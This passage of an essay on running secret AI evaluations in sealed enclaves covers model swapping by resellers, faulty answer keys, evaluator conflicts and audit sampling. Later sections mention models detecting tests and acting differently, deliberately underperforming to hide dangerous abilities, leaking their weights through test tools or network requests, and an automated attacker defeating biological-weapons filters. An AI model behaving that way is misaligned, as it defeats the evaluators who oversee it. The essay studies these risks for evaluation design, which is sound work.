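Compression is another change that a model's text may not reveal. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to distinguish a model's writing from that of its 8-bit version. The classifiers were right 48% to 52% of the time, no better than guessing. A cheating provider could also recognise well-known test prompts and send only those to the genuine model, so the evaluator should write new comparison questions that look like ordinary requests.

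More sensitive checks can instead raise false alarms. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, compared 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model and found measurable differences in 14, which they attribute to compression and low-level software. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that text-based checks can wrongly flag honest providers because of the system prompts those providers add. So a mismatch is a good reason to ask the developer for an explanation, but weak evidence of fraud.

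Some sellers seem to swap models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 endpoints from three unofficial resellers, and 11 failed an identity check. What the resellers sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 37% on a medical exam, compared with 84% through Google's own API. The study gives no reason to suspect developers of swapping their own models, but it shows that customers can use the wrong model for a long time without noticing. Researchers had used services of this kind in 187 papers.

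### Is the test any good?

Outsiders can't inspect a hidden test for wrong answers or bias. If the answer key is wrong for 50 of 1,000 questions, a perfect model scores 950, and a model that knows 60% of the answers scores about 570 instead of 600. The error is larger for better models, so the strongest ones look more alike than they are.

Such faults are common even in tests that thousands of people have read. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023), by Deep Ganguli and others, reports mislabelled and unanswerable questions in the general knowledge test MMLU. Changing the answer labels from (A) to (1) changed scores by about 5%. On a test of social bias, some of the company's models got a perfect score of 0. One of the test's creators, who worked at Anthropic, asked whether the models were answering the questions at all. They weren't, so they showed no bias but were useless.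 If the test had been secret, nobody at Anthropic could have asked that question.

In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (ICLR Blogposts), Hritik Bansal and Pratyush Maini criticise the companies that run private tests. Some of these companies also sell training data to developers whose models they rank. Scale AI, for example, listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers while ranking their models. Such a company has a financial reason to write tests that suit its clients. Even if the company is honest, the people who write its training data may also grade the responses, and they may prefer models that learned to write as they do.

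To simulate this second problem, Bansal and Maini had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stand in for the staff of two rival data companies. Each model wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of one Mistral model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then judged the two copies' responses to about 800 other prompts. Claude preferred the copy trained on its own answers 60.9% of the time, while GPT-4o preferred that copy 49.3% of the time.

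The experiment shows that the two judges disagree, but not which of them is biased. Bansal and Maini conclude that both favour their own copy, GPT-4o by 12.9% and Claude by 10.5%, but they got both figures by dividing the same gap of 93 votes by two different totals. GPT-4o split its votes almost evenly, so it may not have been biased at all. The researchers also say they don't see this favouritism in Scale AI's actual rankings. Their conflict-of-interest argument doesn't depend on the experiment, and their proposal that evaluators publish a statement of their financial ties would take very little effort.

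Disclosure wouldn't reveal a wrong answer key. For that, Rajore and colleagues propose that an independent auditor check a random sample of the hidden questions. If fewer than 95% of the questions are good, the chance that 100 random ones all pass is at most about

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006.

If the auditor finds no bad questions in the sample, that is strong evidence that at least 95% of the test is good. To stop a dishonest evaluator from showing the auditor better questions than it uses, the evaluator first publishes a commitment to each question, and the auditor then chooses which questions the evaluator must reveal. During the real test, the enclave can check that the questions match those commitments.

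This would work well for our evaluator, although it exposes a tenth of the test to the auditor. But requiring a sample with no faults is too strict. If only 2% of the questions were faulty, which would be excellent by the standards of this field, the test would fail the audit 87% of the time. The auditor could publish an estimate instead. If it found 3 faults in a sample of 100, for example, it could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 8% of all the questions are faulty.

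A sample of the questions is less useful for finding what the test omits. A score on a thousand flawless chemistry questions may be weak evidence of whether a model would help someone make a weapon. To find such gaps, an auditor would have to compare the whole test with the claims people base on its score. The auditor could do some of this inside the enclave by running an agreed program on the questions and releasing only the results.

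Accrediting evaluators would help with judgements like these. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate models, which Bucknall and colleagues see as an early form of accreditation. They also suggest basing how much to disclose about a test on its subject, keeping national security tests secret and disclosing more about others.

Published samples, such as the practice prompts for AILuminate, show outsiders the style and difficulty of a test. They are more convincing if someone other than the evaluator picks them at random. Releasing retired questions is better, because anyone can then look for mistakes and recalculate old scores. But corrections may come years after a company or regulator relied on the score, and some questions about weapons will never be safe to publish.

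### Does secrecy make the test weaker?

A secret test makes it harder for developers to help the evaluators. Anthropic's staff made this point after the audit by METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), writing that "we could have helped ARC be more successful in identifying concerning behavior".

Anthropic reports that Claude's scores on HELM, a set of tests from Stanford, were misleading. Anthropic had trained Claude on conversations in a particular format, but HELM gave every developer's model its prompts in a standard one, and Claude sometimes responded oddly as a result. A developer that couldn't see the prompts might never discover such a mistake.

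A low score on a test of dangerous abilities is weaker evidence than a high one. A model that explains how to do something dangerous has shown that it can, but a model that fails to might have succeeded with a more skilled tester.

Bucknall and colleagues answer that wider access can replace much of the developer's help. An evaluator with the helpful-only version doesn't need advice on getting around refusals. An evaluator that can fine-tune the model can look for abilities that ordinary prompts don't bring out. Even general information helps, such as whether the model reasons in private before it responds.

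This is mostly right, but access is only useful to an evaluator whose staff know what to do with it, and a small evaluator may not have such staff. The developer can give much of its help without seeing the questions. It can describe the right prompt format and settings, then help the evaluator practise on invented questions of the same kind. That would have prevented the problem with HELM. The developer would find it much harder to advise on a new testing method without learning what the method is.

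Helping evaluators can also take a lot of the developer's staff time. Anthropic expected its work with ARC to be straightforward, but ended up providing full-time scientific and engineering support. In October 2026, it said it would bring independent evaluators into the company and give them deeper access. It planned to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support such evaluators and protect their independence. Embedded evaluators would learn far more about a model than an enclave test allows, but they would have to keep their test questions secret from the people they work beside.

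### Does the model behave as it would in use?

A model can recognise a test even if it has never seen the questions. Exam questions have a distinctive style, and a request for a bomb recipe with no earlier conversation looks like a safety test. Keeping the questions secret stops the model from memorising them in training, but it doesn't remove these other clues.

Developers and outside testers have reported since 2025 that some strong models write in their reasoning that they are probably being tested. The frequency varies widely with the model and the type of test, and counting these statements misses any model that detects a test without mentioning it. Kili Technology, a data-labelling company, distinguishes detecting a test from acting differently because of it. A model that detects a test may still respond just as it would to a customer.

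The second possibility is the one that would spoil a score. Say a model gives dangerous responses to 10% of the requests in a test when it takes them for real ones, and to none that it recognises as a test. If it recognises half of the requests, the measured rate will be

(1 − 0.5) × 10% = 5%.

If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the evaluator can't correct the score without knowing both how often the model recognises the test and how its behaviour changes. Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to detect emissions tests, but a model might learn to detect tests without anyone intending it.

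Evaluators can make their prompts look more like real ones, for example by basing them on genuine conversations. They can also write two versions of each prompt, one like an exam question and one like an ordinary request, and compare the responses. A large difference would be a warning sign, but a small one would be less informative because the model might have recognised both versions as tests. Access to the model's activations could help show whether it did, but would expose more of the model.

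Tests of ability are less affected, since a model that recognises a mathematics exam usually still tries to get the answers right. But a model might deliberately do badly to hide what it can do, which would be a serious problem in a test of dangerous abilities.

### Which tests fit in a sealed environment

Bucknall and colleagues noted that the 2024 enclave demonstration was limited to benchmarking. This is because a fixed set of questions is the easiest kind of test to seal. Both parties know in advance what goes in and what comes out, and the model needs nothing from outside the enclave.

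| Type of test | What the sealed environment needs | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions | The prompts, the model and a scoring method | Few, once the parties approve the code |
| Live red-teaming | An encrypted connection that stays open for the testers | Full responses leave throughout the test |
| Agent tasks with offline tools | A simulated computer next to the model | Keeping the tools away from the weights |
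| Agent tasks on the internet | Controlled access to outside websites | Requests can reveal the test |

Red-teamers try to make a model misbehave, and they choose each prompt after reading the last response. The enclave therefore has to release full responses throughout the work, possibly for weeks, rather than only a score. The parties can still cap the number and length of the responses, but someone other than the developer would have to check that the testers stay within the agreed limits. Anthropic adds that red-teaming isn't standardised, so two teams may get different results from the same model.

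Automation could make it easier to run red-teaming inside the enclave. In October 2026 Anthropic compared an automated attacker with the people who had entered its competitions to get past its biological weapons filters. The program matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 combinations of 8 questions and 3 generations of filters. It took one or two days, while the people took weeks or months. An evaluator could run a program like this inside the enclave and export only the number of successful attacks. However, the evaluator would need its own attacker, and if that was a large model, the enclave would need enough chips to run both the attacker and the model being tested.

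An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps. For a programming task, the enclave can contain a simulated computer with all the necessary files, so the agent needs no outside connection. But the model must not be able to reach its own weights through that computer, because it might copy some of them into its answer while exploring the machine. The evaluator also has to supply the program that connects the model to its tools, and a poor one can make a capable model fail.

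Secrecy is hardest to maintain when tasks use the live internet. A model researching a particular software flaw will search for it by name, which reveals part of the test to the search company. If Google's model used Google's search engine, the developer would receive the query directly. Any outgoing request could also carry hidden data about the model's weights, so the developer would want to inspect the traffic that the evaluator wants to hide.

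The evaluator could put saved copies of websites in the enclave, which works for tasks with a predictable set of sources. It works badly when the model has to log in to services, deal with other people or find something unexpected. For those tasks, an ordinary API with a contract and new questions for each test is probably still the better choice.
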